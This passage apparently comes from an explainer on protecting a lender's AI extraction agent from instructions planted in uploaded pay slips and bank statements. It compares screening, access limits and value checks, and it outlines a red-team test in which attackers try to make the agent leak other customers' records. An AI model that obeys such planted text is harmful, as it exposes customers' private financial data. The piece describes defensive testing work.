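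If trained models and screening hold up against persistent attackers, the lender can keep its customer look-up, messages and notes field with little risk from planted text. Otherwise, it should use these defences to slow attackers down and rely on access limits to keep one successful attack from exposing the whole database. A value check in code is useful either way, but the lender should test it against encoded values and misleading recipients as well as ordinary mistakes.

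### A test on a real extraction system

A group of lenders could settle much of this by testing copies of their actual systems, filled with invented customers. They would build five versions: one that relies on a trained model and screening, one with restricted access, one with value checks, one that combines all three, and one with no added defence. All five should use the same model and process the same kinds of pay slips and bank statements, including scans and photographs.

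Each version would first process several thousand ordinary documents with no planted text. Reviewers would measure accidental leaks by counting the unneeded values that reached each recipient. They would also count the correct fields that the defence removed and the applications that needed human help, to measure how much each defence disrupted normal processing.

Outside testers who know how the defence works would then attack each version, with up to, say, 200 files for each goal, such as obtaining another customer's record. One team would see only what a real applicant sees, and another would also see the system's logs. The lenders should record how many goals each team reached, how many tries it needed and how many customers' data it obtained, because an average success rate per file would not distinguish one weak scenario from a small weakness in all of them.

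If the testers rarely got past the trained model and screening, people who favour blocking injected instructions would have a strong case for leaving the agent's tools in place. If the testers often got past those defences but could extract only data from their own documents in the restricted version, the case for limiting access would be stronger. If the value checks stopped both the accidents and the attempts to send other customers' data, the lender might be able to relax some of its access limits.

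The laboratory part still wouldn't show how often real customers submit doctored files. To measure that, the lenders would have to scan their live uploads for hidden text, have people check a random sample for visible instructions, and publish the counts along with the number of documents processed.
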